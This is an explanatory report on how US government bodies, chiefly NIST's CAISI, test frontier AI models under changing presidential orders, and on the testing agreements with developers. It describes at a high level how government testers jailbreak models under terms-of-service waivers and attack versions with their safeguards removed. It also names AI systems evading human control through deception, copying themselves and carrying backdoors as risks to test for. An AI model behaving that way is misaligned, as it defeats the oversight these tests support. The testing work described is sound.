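# Government-Directed Testing of AI Models by National Standards Bodies, and Its Effect on Testing Agreements with Developers

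## What a standards body is and why it tests AI models

Several governments now test the most capable AI models themselves, mainly to find out whether a model could help someone break into computer networks or make a biological or chemical weapon. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does much of this work. CAISI is a small unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Department of Commerce agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. It has no power to make a company hand over a model, so it depends on testing agreements, which are voluntary written agreements that give the government access to a developer's models for testing and research. These agreements tend to change when the government changes what it wants CAISI to look for, and in May 2026 CAISI announced agreements it had renegotiated for that reason.

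It is not obvious that a measurement agency should be doing this.

### What NIST does

Congress founded NIST in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards. American manufacturers' measurement system then lagged behind those of Britain and Germany, according to WBDG, a reference guide for the building trade, and the new laboratory was supposed to close the gap. The agency took its present name in 1988, when its mandate grew beyond calibration to helping industry develop new technology, according to *NIST*, by the engineering association IEEE.

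Most of NIST's work is routine. It calibrates instruments so that, for example, a factory's gauges agree with its customer's. It also sells reference materials, which are samples whose composition it has carefully established. A laboratory that measures lead in drinking water can test one of these samples and compare its result with NIST's to check its readings. The agency also publishes reference data on physical and chemical properties, accredits testing laboratories and keeps the National Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue of known security flaws in software.

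A technical standard is an agreed way of making or measuring something, and companies usually follow one because their customers and suppliers do. To help develop standards, NIST supplies technical knowledge, circulates drafts and revises them after criticism. It has begun to treat AI testing the same way. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened a draft guide for public comment on 24 November, with a deadline of 22 February. "Uplift" is the help a model gives a person beyond what that person could already do, and "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the federal government's new term for AI. The finished guide will be voluntary. Such guidance becomes binding only when a law, a regulator or a contract refers to it.

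NIST also has something like a reference material for AI. In July 2026 it presented the AI Technology Evaluation, a platform that supplies exclusive data for grading models in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). A steel sample stays useful however many laboratories have handled it, but a set of exam questions loses its value once it has circulated, because a model trained on the questions can score well without having the ability the test was meant to measure. Max Fenkell, head of policy at Scale AI, which builds AI tests with CAISI, gave this reason for withholding test data in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). So NIST, which normally publishes its methods so that others can repeat them, has to keep some of its AI work private.

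### How it differs from a regulator and an intelligence agency

Car safety shows how a standards body differs from a regulator. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) draws a comparison with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crashes vehicles with dummies inside, analyses and publishes the data, and sets national safety standards. A manufacturer may not sell a new car that fails those standards. NIST could run the same crash test just as carefully, but it could not stop the manufacturer from selling the car.

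Intelligence agencies also differ from NIST in their secrecy. An agency may know which weapons or networks an adversary is interested in, which a public laboratory usually does not. But outsiders cannot check its methods, and it may want to use the model it is testing for its own purposes. The second concern has some basis. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, limited its Mythos Preview model to about 40 organisations because of the model's hacking ability, and the National Security Agency was reportedly a user, according to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026).

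CAISI is nearer the open end. The Commerce Department's June 2025 *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* gave it the lead on *unclassified* evaluations of national security risks. In practice, the boundary is blurred. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that the May 2026 agreements support testing in classified environments, and that specialists from other agencies can take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, which CAISI convenes. This overlap seems hard to avoid, because judging whether a model's advice on a nerve agent would work requires a tester who knows the right answer, and many people with that knowledge hold security clearances.

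### Why governments turned to it

NIST was chosen partly for its technical competence. It already had a voluntary guide to managing the risks of AI, the AI Risk Management Framework, and long experience of judging whether a measurement means what people think it means. Laurie Locascio, then its director, spoke of establishing the "measurement science" behind safe AI when the Commerce Department expanded the leadership of its new testing institute in April 2024. But NIST did not have a ready-made team of AI testers. None of the five people named in the department's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* came straight from NIST, although one, Mark Latonero, had worked there earlier. The job of designing and running the tests went to Paul Christiano, who had led the language model alignment team at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and had founded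 a non-profit research organisation. NIST mostly contributed a method, a reputation and a place in government where such people could work.

The reputation matters a good deal to industry. Fenkell told FedScoop that Scale's partnership with the centre grew out of the company's own dealings with it, and ABC News reported that by August 2026 OpenAI was asking policymakers to give the centre more money and support. These are signs of real goodwill, but one would also expect companies to support an agency that can neither fine them nor stop a release. Their support is therefore weak evidence that the centre is the right tester and not just one they are comfortable with.

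Successive administrations have treated the lack of enforcement power as an advantage. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes a speech in which Lutnick said he wanted a place that could answer the question "Has someone checked out this model?" and added that "we're not going to regulate it". A sensible argument for this approach is that a developer has less reason to hide a dangerous flaw from NIST, which should respond with technical advice, than from a regulator, which might use it as evidence against the developer. But if the developer ignores the advice, CAISI can take no further action of its own.

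Governments can also test AI models outside a standards body. Britain put its testing institute, now the UK AI Security Institute, in a ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. CAISI's allocation is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, ABC News reported.

### What the tests involve

These models are *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Mythos Preview was one in April 2026. A model can stop being a frontier model as developers release newer ones, even if it remains just as able to do harm.

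An *evaluation* is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its protections hold. One example is DualChem, the first test from the partnership between Scale and CAISI. The government chose chemistry as the subject. Experts assembled 600 questions on topics such as molecular design and synthesis, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. The questions are deliberately ambiguous. A procedure for synthesising a protein, for instance, could be used to make a useful material or a harmful one. Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models on the questions, FedScoop reported. Models generally answered about half correctly, and the best reached about 67%. These scores measure chemical knowledge but indicate uplift only indirectly, because a beginner given a correct answer would still have to carry out the laboratory work, which the test does not cover.

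*Safeguards* are the training and filters that make a model refuse or block harmful requests, such as a request for instructions to make a nerve agent. DualChem found that models often recognised that a question might have a harmful use and answered it anyway. Madhu Sehwag, Scale's research lead, had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. Evaluators have reason to test a model with its safeguards on, to see what an ordinary user could get from it, and with them off, to see what the model is able to do. According to NIST, developers frequently give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards for the second kind of test.

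A *pre-deployment evaluation* takes place before the developer releases the model. It is useful mainly because a developer that learns of a gap in its safeguards before launch can close it before the public finds it. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on advanced unreleased models. NIST gave that total in a passage that also covered assessments after release, so the number of pre-deployment evaluations may well be lower.

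Releasing an *open-weight model* has different consequences because anyone can download and run its parameters (the numbers that training produces and that determine the model's behaviour). The Chinese company Z.ai released such a model, GLM-5.2, on 16 June 2026, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists CAISI's assessment of it among its updates. Evaluators need no agreement to test an open-weight model, but the developer cannot recall copies already downloaded, and a user with some skill can remove the safeguards with further training.

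### From safety institute to CAISI

The centre has had three names in three years. In October 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI that gave the Commerce Department a set of duties. The department created the US AI Safety Institute the following month, according to Mitchell, and placed it within NIST, partly to carry out those duties.

The institute's future was in doubt for some months after Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025. According to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025), officials were planning that new name at the end of May, and an early draft of the announcement left the institute's responsibilities largely unchanged. On 3 June Lutnick dropped "safety" from the name and announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which he made industry's primary point of contact in the federal government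 for testing commercial AI systems. He presented this as a break with the past, complaining of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security".

The extent of the change is debatable. In a statement reported in MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation described it as a continuation of the institute's "core mission" under a new name, with support from lawmakers and industry groups. The centre stayed within NIST and kept working through voluntary agreements, but its new instructions directed it towards security threats and competition with foreign AI, and away from the broader language of safety.

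The events of 2026 were more disruptive. In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, to run CAISI, but reversed its decision while he was still joining and appointed Chris Fall, a former director of the Department of Energy's Office of Science. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave security agencies a leading role in a new classified test of models' hacking abilities. Fall resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The post still had no permanent holder in early November.

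On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", a change announced in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), and CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The order takes its definition of super intelligence from the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence, as Giella (2026) pointed out in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, so the new term did not by itself change the centre's scope. The testing agreements of May 2026 and the assessment of GLM-5.2 use the older name, CAISI.

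A less visible change may matter more. ABC News reported in November, citing two anonymous former officials, that the White House had recently begun informally overseeing the centre as well, and that staff had been asked to report to one of its offices. Critics fear that officials could soften findings to suit the technology industry, while others expect the connection to bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could happen. But companies and outside experts trusted a standards body in part because its measurements did not depend on who was in office, and reporting to the White House makes that independence harder to believe.

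A government test of an AI model normally follows the same steps, whichever agency runs it. Political leaders instruct the agency to test. The agency reaches an agreement with the developer, unless anyone can download the model. Evaluators test the model and share the result with officials, usually with the developer, and less often with the public. The final step is the response, which may be a stronger safeguard, a delayed release or no action.

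## How governments instruct an agency to test

Between 2023 and 2026, two American presidents and a commerce secretary issued instructions on testing AI models, in documents with quite different legal force. A document's legal force determines how easily a successor can undo its instructions and whether companies must comply with them.

### Orders, memoranda, budgets and statutes

An executive order is a numbered public instruction from the president to executive branch agencies. A new president can revoke it with a signature, even on the first day in office. A presidential memorandum has much the same force over agencies and is just as easy to replace. Presidents often use memoranda for national security, where part of the instruction may be secret. The AI memoranda of 2024 and 2026 both provided for a classified annex. A cabinet secretary's direction covers only that secretary's department,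 and the secretary can change it at any time.

All three bind agencies, but only loosely. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Donald Trump issued in June 2026, applies only as far as existing law and available money allow. It also creates no right that anyone could enforce against the government in court, so an agency that misses a deadline may have to explain itself to the White House, but an outsider cannot sue over it. Executive orders normally carry the same clauses.

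A budget line comes from Congress and usually lasts one fiscal year. It limits what an agency can spend on a task and places no duty on companies. A statute takes longest to make and to undo, since Congress has to pass another law to repeal it, but it can bind companies directly. CAISI exists by decision of the Commerce Department and had no statute in June 2026. That month, a House committee advanced a bill from Representative Jay Obernolte to put the centre into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Such a law would stop a commerce secretary from closing the centre by announcement, but developers could still refuse a test unless Congress also required them to accept testing.

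A president normally cannot require developers to take part in testing by order alone. The Constitution gives Congress the power to make laws, so an order that binds private companies has to rest on the Constitution itself or on a statute that already delegates the power. In the best-known case, President Harry Truman ordered the government in 1952 to take over the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he could not do so without authority from Congress. For the same reason, if a president orders NIST to test models, NIST has to try, but developers can decline. CAISI cannot require them to take part through its own regulations either, as the law firm Steptoe has pointed out. A president who wants something from developers therefore has to rely on an existing law that supports the demand, as Joe Biden did in 2023.

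### The 2023 order and its reporting duty

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The order (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14110*, 2023) gave NIST 270 days, until late July 2024, to write guidelines for building safe AI systems and for "red-teaming" them, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its flaws. NIST also had to start work on benchmarks for harmful capabilities, particularly in cybersecurity and biosecurity. These tasks concerned how others should test, while the Department of Energy had the more hands-on job of developing tools to judge whether a model's output could pose a nuclear, biological or chemical threat, or endanger critical infrastructure.

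The duty on companies stood in a separate section. Biden gave the Commerce Department 90 days to require reports from any company that was developing, or intended to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". This meant a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters that was very good, or could easily be made very good, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples:

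- helping non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, against a wide range of targets
- evading human control through deception

A model counted even if its safeguards blocked such uses.

The developer had to report its training plans, who held the model's parameters, how it protected them from theft, and how the model had performed in red-team tests. Until NIST finished its guidance, the report had to include any tests the developer had run on certain subjects, including biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and the model's ability to copy itself.

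It is hard to know what a model can do before it is trained, so the order used computing power as a provisional trigger. The duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. Owners also had to report computing clusters with a theoretical maximum speed of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at that speed would reach the general threshold in 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days. Real clusters run well below their theoretical maximum and would take longer, so the requirement seems aimed at clusters that could produce a reportable model within weeks.

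The order cited the Defense Production Act as its legal basis. This 1950 law gives the president certain powers over industry for national defence, including the power to collect information from companies. The act is mainly about supply, so Biden's lawyers described the duty as a way to ensure the "continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI". The duty fitted that purpose rather loosely, because the government learns little from a red-team result on biological weapons about whether it will be able to obtain AI when it needs it. A defender of the order could reply that the armed forces cannot depend on a product whose dangers nobody has disclosed to them.

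Biden told the Commerce Department to propose related rules that would make American cloud providers report foreign customers who used their machines to train large models. He based this order on a different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which applies during a declared national emergency. An emergency over foreign cyberattacks was already in effect.

Even this order, the most demanding of the period, required developers only to give the government information, including the results of their own tests. It did not require them to give government testers access to their models.

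Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office, through an order that also cancelled many of Biden's others (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The reporting duty had lasted less than fifteen months. Later that month, Trump signed another order requiring White House advisers to review everything that agencies had done under the revoked order (Federal Register, 2025).

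The testing institute was vulnerable to that review. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, had called the order's tasks the institute's "first priority" in the Commerce Department's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*. The revocation took away much of the institute's work but did not abolish it, because the department, not the order, had created it.

### The October 2024 memorandum

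By then the institute had another set of instructions. On 24 October 2024 Biden issued a memorandum on AI and national security, and the White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024) was much more specific about testing than the order had been. The institute had 180 days, until 22 April 2025, to pursue tests of at least two frontier models before their release. The tests were to find out whether a model could:

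- aid offensive cyber operations
- speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons
- carry out malicious behaviour autonomously
- automate the development of other models with these abilities

The task was "subject to private sector cooperation", and the institute only had to *pursue* the testing. It would arguably have complied even if it had asked every leading developer and all of them had refused.

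The memorandum also divided the work into unclassified and classified testing. The institute led unclassified testing and was the developers' main contact. The National Security Agency had 120 days to build a capability for rapid classified tests of cyber threats. The Department of Energy led on nuclear risk and had to complete its first evaluation of a frontier model within 30 days of receiving one. Agencies that tested models for safety had to send their results to the institute within 30 days. At least once a year, the institute had to report to the president on its findings, whether developers had needed to fix anything, and how good the available test methods were. The memorandum explicitly left it to other agencies to check whether a model was suitable for the government's own national security work.

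All of these deadlines fell after Biden had left office. Trump revoked the 2023 order immediately but did not rescind the memorandum until June 2026. For more than sixteen months, his agencies formally had testing instructions from Biden that elaborated on an order no longer in force. The memorandum is therefore weak evidence of what the agencies actually did during that period.

### The instructions of 2025

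Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's statement of June 2025, which renamed the institute CAISI, set six tasks but no dates. The Commerce Department said CAISI was to make voluntary agreements with developers and focus its evaluations on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Lutnick did not define "demonstrable", but the word seems intended to exclude dangers that nobody can yet show in a test. The phrase "such as" allows CAISI to evaluate some risks beyond the three named. Those three did not include autonomous behaviour, discrimination or privacy, which had all appeared in the 2024 memorandum.

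Lutnick also directed CAISI to assess the abilities of foreign adversaries' AI systems, how widely people were adopting them, and whether they contained backdoors, which are hidden ways for an outsider to gain access or change how a system behaves. He gave the centre the diplomatic task of helping to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. This task fits poorly with measurement, because a foreign regulator reading a CAISI evaluation might reasonably wonder whether the centre was testing impartially or promoting American technology.

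America's AI Action Plan, a government-wide policy document, followed the next month. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy led the drafting and oversees the plan, according to a hearing charter from the House Science Committee (2026). The plan lists its tasks as "recommended policy actions", which is weaker language than an order uses. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) gives CAISI the lead in evaluating frontier systems for national security risks "in partnership with frontier AI developers". The risks it names are cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. The plan's reason for starting with American models is that they are the most capable, so their dangers probably preview what adversaries will soon have.

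CAISI was also to study Chinese frontier models for censorship and for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's talking points, and to publish the results where appropriate. Under other recommendations, it would help write evaluation guidance for federal agencies and join a hackathon in which academics would look for weaknesses in AI systems. Hardly any of the testing tasks had a timetable, though CAISI was to convene a meeting on evaluation methods at least twice a year.

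Neither 2025 document required developers to do anything. The plan did suggest that regulators explore, over time, using evaluations when they apply existing law to AI, and Steptoe saw this as a possible route from CAISI's findings to eventual regulation. In that case, a regulator with its own statutory powers would impose the requirements. Meanwhile, CAISI had to get access by consent, through the agreements it rewrote in May 2026.

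### Memorandum 11

Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 on 5 June 2026, replacing Biden's memorandum of October 2024. Three days earlier, Executive Order 14409 had paired the classified cyber test with a voluntary pre-release review. The memorandum went to the defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence chiefs, among others, but not to the commerce secretary, and it does not mention NIST or CAISI.

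The National Security Agency, acting under the defence secretary, and the Director of National Intelligence had 120 days, until early October 2026, to submit standard methods for testing AI used in national security. They and the energy secretary were also to form partnerships with "willing" companies to protect advanced AI from theft. These partnerships could include joint red-team exercises.

In 2024, Biden asked the institute to test whether a model could help an attacker, whoever was using it. These methods have a different purpose, because Trump's memorandum is mostly about whether an AI system that soldiers or intelligence officers depend on will work reliably, resist attack and stay under their control. A model that passes one kind of test could still fail the other.

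The memorandum has some force over companies because the government is a customer. Agencies must, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that have repeatedly violated its policies. One policy is that no company may be able to switch off, degrade or secretly alter an AI system that the armed forces rely on. Agencies can waive the rule for up to a year at a time for certain reasons, including testing arrangements. The clause has little effect on a developer with no government contracts, though such a developer may have other reasons to be careful. The Congressional Research Service noted that by July the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

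Replacing the 2024 memorandum also ended the institute's formal duty to report to the president every year and its right to receive other agencies' results within 30 days. CAISI kept its role under Lutnick's direction and the Action Plan, but both are easier to ignore than the memorandum was.

### How the named risks changed

The table shows which risks each text singled out for testing or evaluation. A dash means the text set no such task for that risk.

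| Risk | Order 14110, October 2023 | Memorandum, October 2024 | Lutnick's direction, June 2025 | Action Plan, July 2025 | Memorandum 11, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Security of the government's own AI |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Yes | Yes, led by Energy | – | Yes | – |
| Autonomous behaviour or loss of human control | Yes | Yes | – | Research and a hackathon | Control of AI in government use |
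| Discrimination, privacy and civil rights | Harmful or discriminatory outputs | "As appropriate" | – | – | – |
| Foreign AI: backdoors and influence | – | – | Yes | Yes, plus Chinese censorship | Intelligence analysis |

Cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons appear in every text up to 2025. The largest changes came that year, when autonomous behaviour and civil rights were removed from CAISI's list and foreign models were added. The Congressional Research Service describes a broader shift from AI safety to AI security. The table largely supports that, although the weapons risks at the centre of the current programme were already included under Biden.

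The absence of biological weapons from the last column is poor evidence that the administration had lost interest in them, because Memorandum 11 concerns the government's own use of AI. NIST's budget request for the following year still included chemical and biological testing by CAISI.

### Money and staff

An instruction to test does not come with money. Executive Order 14409, for instance, relied on funds Congress had already appropriated for other work, according to the Congressional Research Service. For fiscal year 2026, which ended on 30 September, Congress set aside "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement and "up to" $10 million of AI funding for CAISI, in an explanatory statement quoted by Federal Budget IQ. NIST's AI work as a whole therefore had a guaranteed minimum, while CAISI had only a maximum.

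NIST's own figure is slightly higher. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) put CAISI's funding at $11.0 million in June and showed a request for $28.0 million in fiscal 2027. The extra money would pay for work on cyber, chemical and biological threats, analysis of Chinese frontier models, and assessments of how fast AI is progressing. FedScoop (2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had told Obernolte at a hearing in January that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources".

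But the same request would shrink NIST, the agency that houses CAISI. Excluding projects that individual members of Congress had added, NIST's total would fall from $1,184 million to $854 million, and funding for its laboratories from $844 million to $729 million. The House's draft gave the laboratories $725 million. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* proposed $1.1 billion for NIST overall. Neither chamber's published totals show how much CAISI would receive, so $11 million is the safer figure for judging what it can do now.

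If a technical employee costs $250,000 a year including overheads, $11 million would pay for only 44 of them and leave nothing for computing, outside experts or secure facilities. The $250,000 figure is a guess, and probably low for this field. NIST describes CAISI's teams as small, with offices in Washington and San Francisco. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports a wide belief that CAISI has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington.

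Hiring more such people would be difficult even with the money. CAISI employs only US citizens and expects most of them to work in person, while many qualified researchers are foreign nationals or earn far more at the companies whose models they would be testing. The centre tries to do more by bringing in guest researchers and working with non-profit organisations, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*. A team of this size still has to choose which models to examine closely, and adding Chinese models in 2025 left less time for American ones unless its staff also grew.

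## What the testing agreements say and how new instructions changed them

CAISI has announced agreements with five American developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed theirs in August 2024, when CAISI was still the US AI Safety Institute. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026, and NIST then disclosed that it had renegotiated the two older agreements to fit the 2025 instructions.

### The first agreements

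Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum of understanding with the U.S. AI Safety Institute, setting out what they intended to do together. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* (29 August 2024), the institute would receive "major new models" from each company before and after their public release. Government and company researchers would study how to measure a model's abilities and risks, and how to reduce the risks. The institute also planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

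NIST did not define "major", so a developer could perhaps leave out a modest update. It also set no minimum time between a developer handing over a model and releasing it. Testers who get a model three days before launch can run a prepared set of questions, but they have little time to look for unexpected weaknesses, and the developer has even less time to repair them.

Sixteen companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had earlier accepted voluntary safety commitments under President Biden. FedScoop noted that the new agreements went further because they let the government review the models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed "pre-release testing of our future models" in a statement quoted by SC Media, and said he thought it was important for this to happen at the national level. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024) placed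 the agreements amid a growing push for regulation, which included a competing state proposal, a controversial AI bill in California.

Within a few months of gaining access, the institute tested OpenAI's o1 jointly with the British institute before the company released the model on 5 December 2024, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*.

Biden's instruction to test at least two frontier models before release came on 24 October 2024, eight weeks after Anthropic and OpenAI signed their testing agreements. *Intersections of AI Work at NIST* (Locascio, 2024), a presentation by NIST's then director to the agency's advisers, lists that task and names the two agreements as a way for the institute to evaluate highly capable models. The White House may have settled on "at least two" because the institute already had two willing companies, in which case the agreements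 shaped the 2024 instruction.

### The agreements of May 2026

Work under the 2024 memoranda continued through the change of president. In September 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI both published accounts of security flaws that government testers had found in their systems. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) presented this work as part of President Trump's effort, set out in the AI Action Plan, to protect American companies from AI security risks. NIST added that CAISI had been helping developers in this area "for the last year". The plan was two months old, so most of that year's help came before it.

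On 5 May 2026 NIST announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Meta, another large American developer, was not among them. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind* describes the new agreements as building on earlier partnerships that "have been renegotiated" to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the Action Plan. NIST did not name the earlier partners, but a spokesperson told reporters that the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs" (memorandums of understanding), according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. NIST did not disclose the date of the renegotiation or which clauses changed.

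Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* gives more detail about the company's agreement, which covers joint work to test its frontier models, assess their safeguards and reduce risks to national security and large-scale public safety. Microsoft would develop methods with NIST for "adversarial assessments", which probe a system for unexpected behaviour and ways to misuse it, and would share frameworks, datasets and procedures so that others could repeat the tests. It would also use its tools for detecting compromised models. This fits fairly well with Lutnick's direction to look for backdoors, although he was mainly concerned with foreign systems.

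NIST used "safety" in the headline and most paragraphs of its August 2024 announcement. Its later announcement refers to security throughout and does not mention safety, although Microsoft still wrote of "safety, security, and robustness risks". The companies' technical work may have changed less than the government's public wording.

### Legal form and missing clauses

NIST and the companies announced the agreements in summaries, and no full text appears to be public. Even the Congressional Research Service quoted NIST's press release to describe the 2024 terms. It added that those agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing, which may explain why outsiders know so little about them.

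The best official description of the terms is a table in a slide presentation. In March 2026 NIST (2026) told its advisory committee that CAISI's memoranda of understanding provided:

- privileged access to models before and after release
- confidential sharing of evaluation results, to improve safeguards and develop test methods
- a waiver of the company's terms of service, so that testers could "jailbreak" models (get round their safeguards) and probe them for security flaws

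The waiver gives government testers the developer's advance permission to try to defeat a model's safeguards. Developers' ordinary terms of service usually forbid such attempts, and a user who keeps trying may lose the account. Testers have to try repeatedly, often with hundreds of variations on the same attack.

NIST distinguishes these memoranda from cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs), a type of contract that federal law provides for joint research. CAISI uses CRADAs and data agreements with outside organisations such as Scale AI and the non-profit evaluator METR, mainly to obtain private tests and data. Statute sets rules for CRADAs on who owns inventions and how commercial information is protected, but the parties to a memorandum have to write in whatever protection they want. A memorandum is also easier to change, which must have helped when the instructions changed.

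*OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described the 2024 memoranda as not legally binding. This is probably right, since memoranda of understanding usually aren't. OpenAI calls its agreement "voluntary", but a company can also enter a binding contract voluntarily. Individual clauses can also have legal effect when the rest of a document does not. For example, a developer that had waived its terms of service would find it hard to sue a tester for breaking them. NIST's description of its memoranda in general includes this waiver. NIST has not confirmed the legal form of the three agreements made in May 2026, though they are most likely memoranda too.

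Four questions matter most to a developer's lawyers, and the public record answers them unevenly.

CAISI shares results confidentially, but NIST has not explained whether a developer can stop it from publishing them or which officials may read them. Confidentiality cannot be absolute, since NIST published an account of the o1 test. The memoranda might allow publication only with the company's consent, but this is a guess. Federal law also makes it a crime for government employees to disclose a company's trade secrets without authorisation, so developers have some protection whatever the memoranda provide.

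**Liability.** Nothing is known about the liability terms apart from the waiver. Neither NIST nor the companies have said how the agreements deal with responsibility for the damage if someone stole an unprotected model from a government laboratory.

NIST has not described any notice period or exit clause for ending the agreements. If the memoranda are not binding, either side can presumably stop cooperating at any time, perhaps after giving notice.

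**Delaying a release.** No announcement mentions a power to hold back a model, and NIST writes of "voluntary product improvements". CAISI also has no regulatory power to block a release, so it is safe to infer that these agreements let a developer release a model over CAISI's objections. No public document shows whether a developer has promised to wait for the results.

### Comparing the terms

The 2026 announcement covers more than the 2024 one, but several of the apparently new terms describe things testers were already doing or had instructions to do. A dash in the table means the announcement did not mention the term, though the agreement may still include it.

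| Term | Announced August 2024 | Announced May 2026 | Earlier practice or instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access before release | Yes, for "major new models" | Yes | Test of o1, late 2024 |
| Access and assessment after release | Yes | Yes | Test of ChatGPT Agent, 2025 |
| Joint research | Yes | Yes | Research on Anthropic's safeguards by 2025 |
| Feedback to the developer | Yes | Yes, for voluntary improvements | Fixes by both companies in 2025 |
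| Role for the British institute | Yes | – | Joint work in 2024 and 2025 |
| Models with reduced or removed safeguards | – | Yes, "frequently" | Anthropic supplied them by September 2025 |
| Evaluators from other agencies | – | Yes | Taskforce formed in November 2024 |
| Testing in classified settings | – | Yes | Task in Biden's memorandum, October 2024 |
| Informing government about international AI competition | – | Yes | Lutnick's direction, June 2025 |
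| Waiver of terms of service | – | – | In NIST's slides, March 2026 |
| Confidential sharing of results | – | – | In NIST's slides, March 2026 |

The rows also differ in how strong a commitment they describe. NIST wrote in May 2026 that CAISI *will* conduct pre-deployment evaluations, which is close to a promise. But developers "frequently provide" models with fewer safeguards, which describes a habit, so a developer could decline to supply such a model and perhaps still keep to its agreement. Evaluators from other agencies "may participate", which permits them to take part but doesn't commit them to it.

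Anthropic is the best-documented case of that habit. Its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the company gave government testers versions of its models ranging from completely unprotected to fully protected. Testers developed attacks on the easier versions and refined them against the harder ones. They also received documents about the design of the safeguards, lists of known weaknesses, the company's detailed rules on prohibited requests, and live scores from the filters that screen conversations for harmful content. At critical times, the two sides were in daily contact. This goes well beyond the August 2024 wording, "access to major new models", and Anthropic described it almost eight months before NIST announced the renegotiated terms.

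Anthropic wrote about the American and British testers together, without separating what each had received. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), which does separate them, CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates websites and software for its user, and later attacked the released version. OpenAI mentioned "helpful-only" models, which have certain protections removed, only in connection with the British institute. There is therefore good evidence that Anthropic gave governments unprotected models before 2026, but no public evidence that OpenAI gave any to CAISI.

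OpenAI's work with CAISI also expanded without a new written agreement. The two had worked together for more than a year on evaluations of cyber, chemical and biological capabilities, and in July 2025 they added the security of OpenAI's own products, which nobody had mentioned when the memorandum was signed. Anthropic also said that its work with the two governments began as "initial consultations" and grew into continuous access. A memorandum that sets out a framework allows this kind of expansion, and the working relationship may be a better guide than the document to what CAISI gets.

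Testing in classified settings is the least documented of the 2026 terms. If an expert wants to test whether a model can correct an error in a weapon design, and the correct answer is secret, typing the question into the company's ordinary servers would take the secret out of the government's control. To prevent this, either the company must install a copy of the model on a secure government system or the government must approve the company's machines for secret material. NIST wrote only that the agreements "support" such testing. It did not describe the arrangement or report that a classified test had taken place under one of the agreements.

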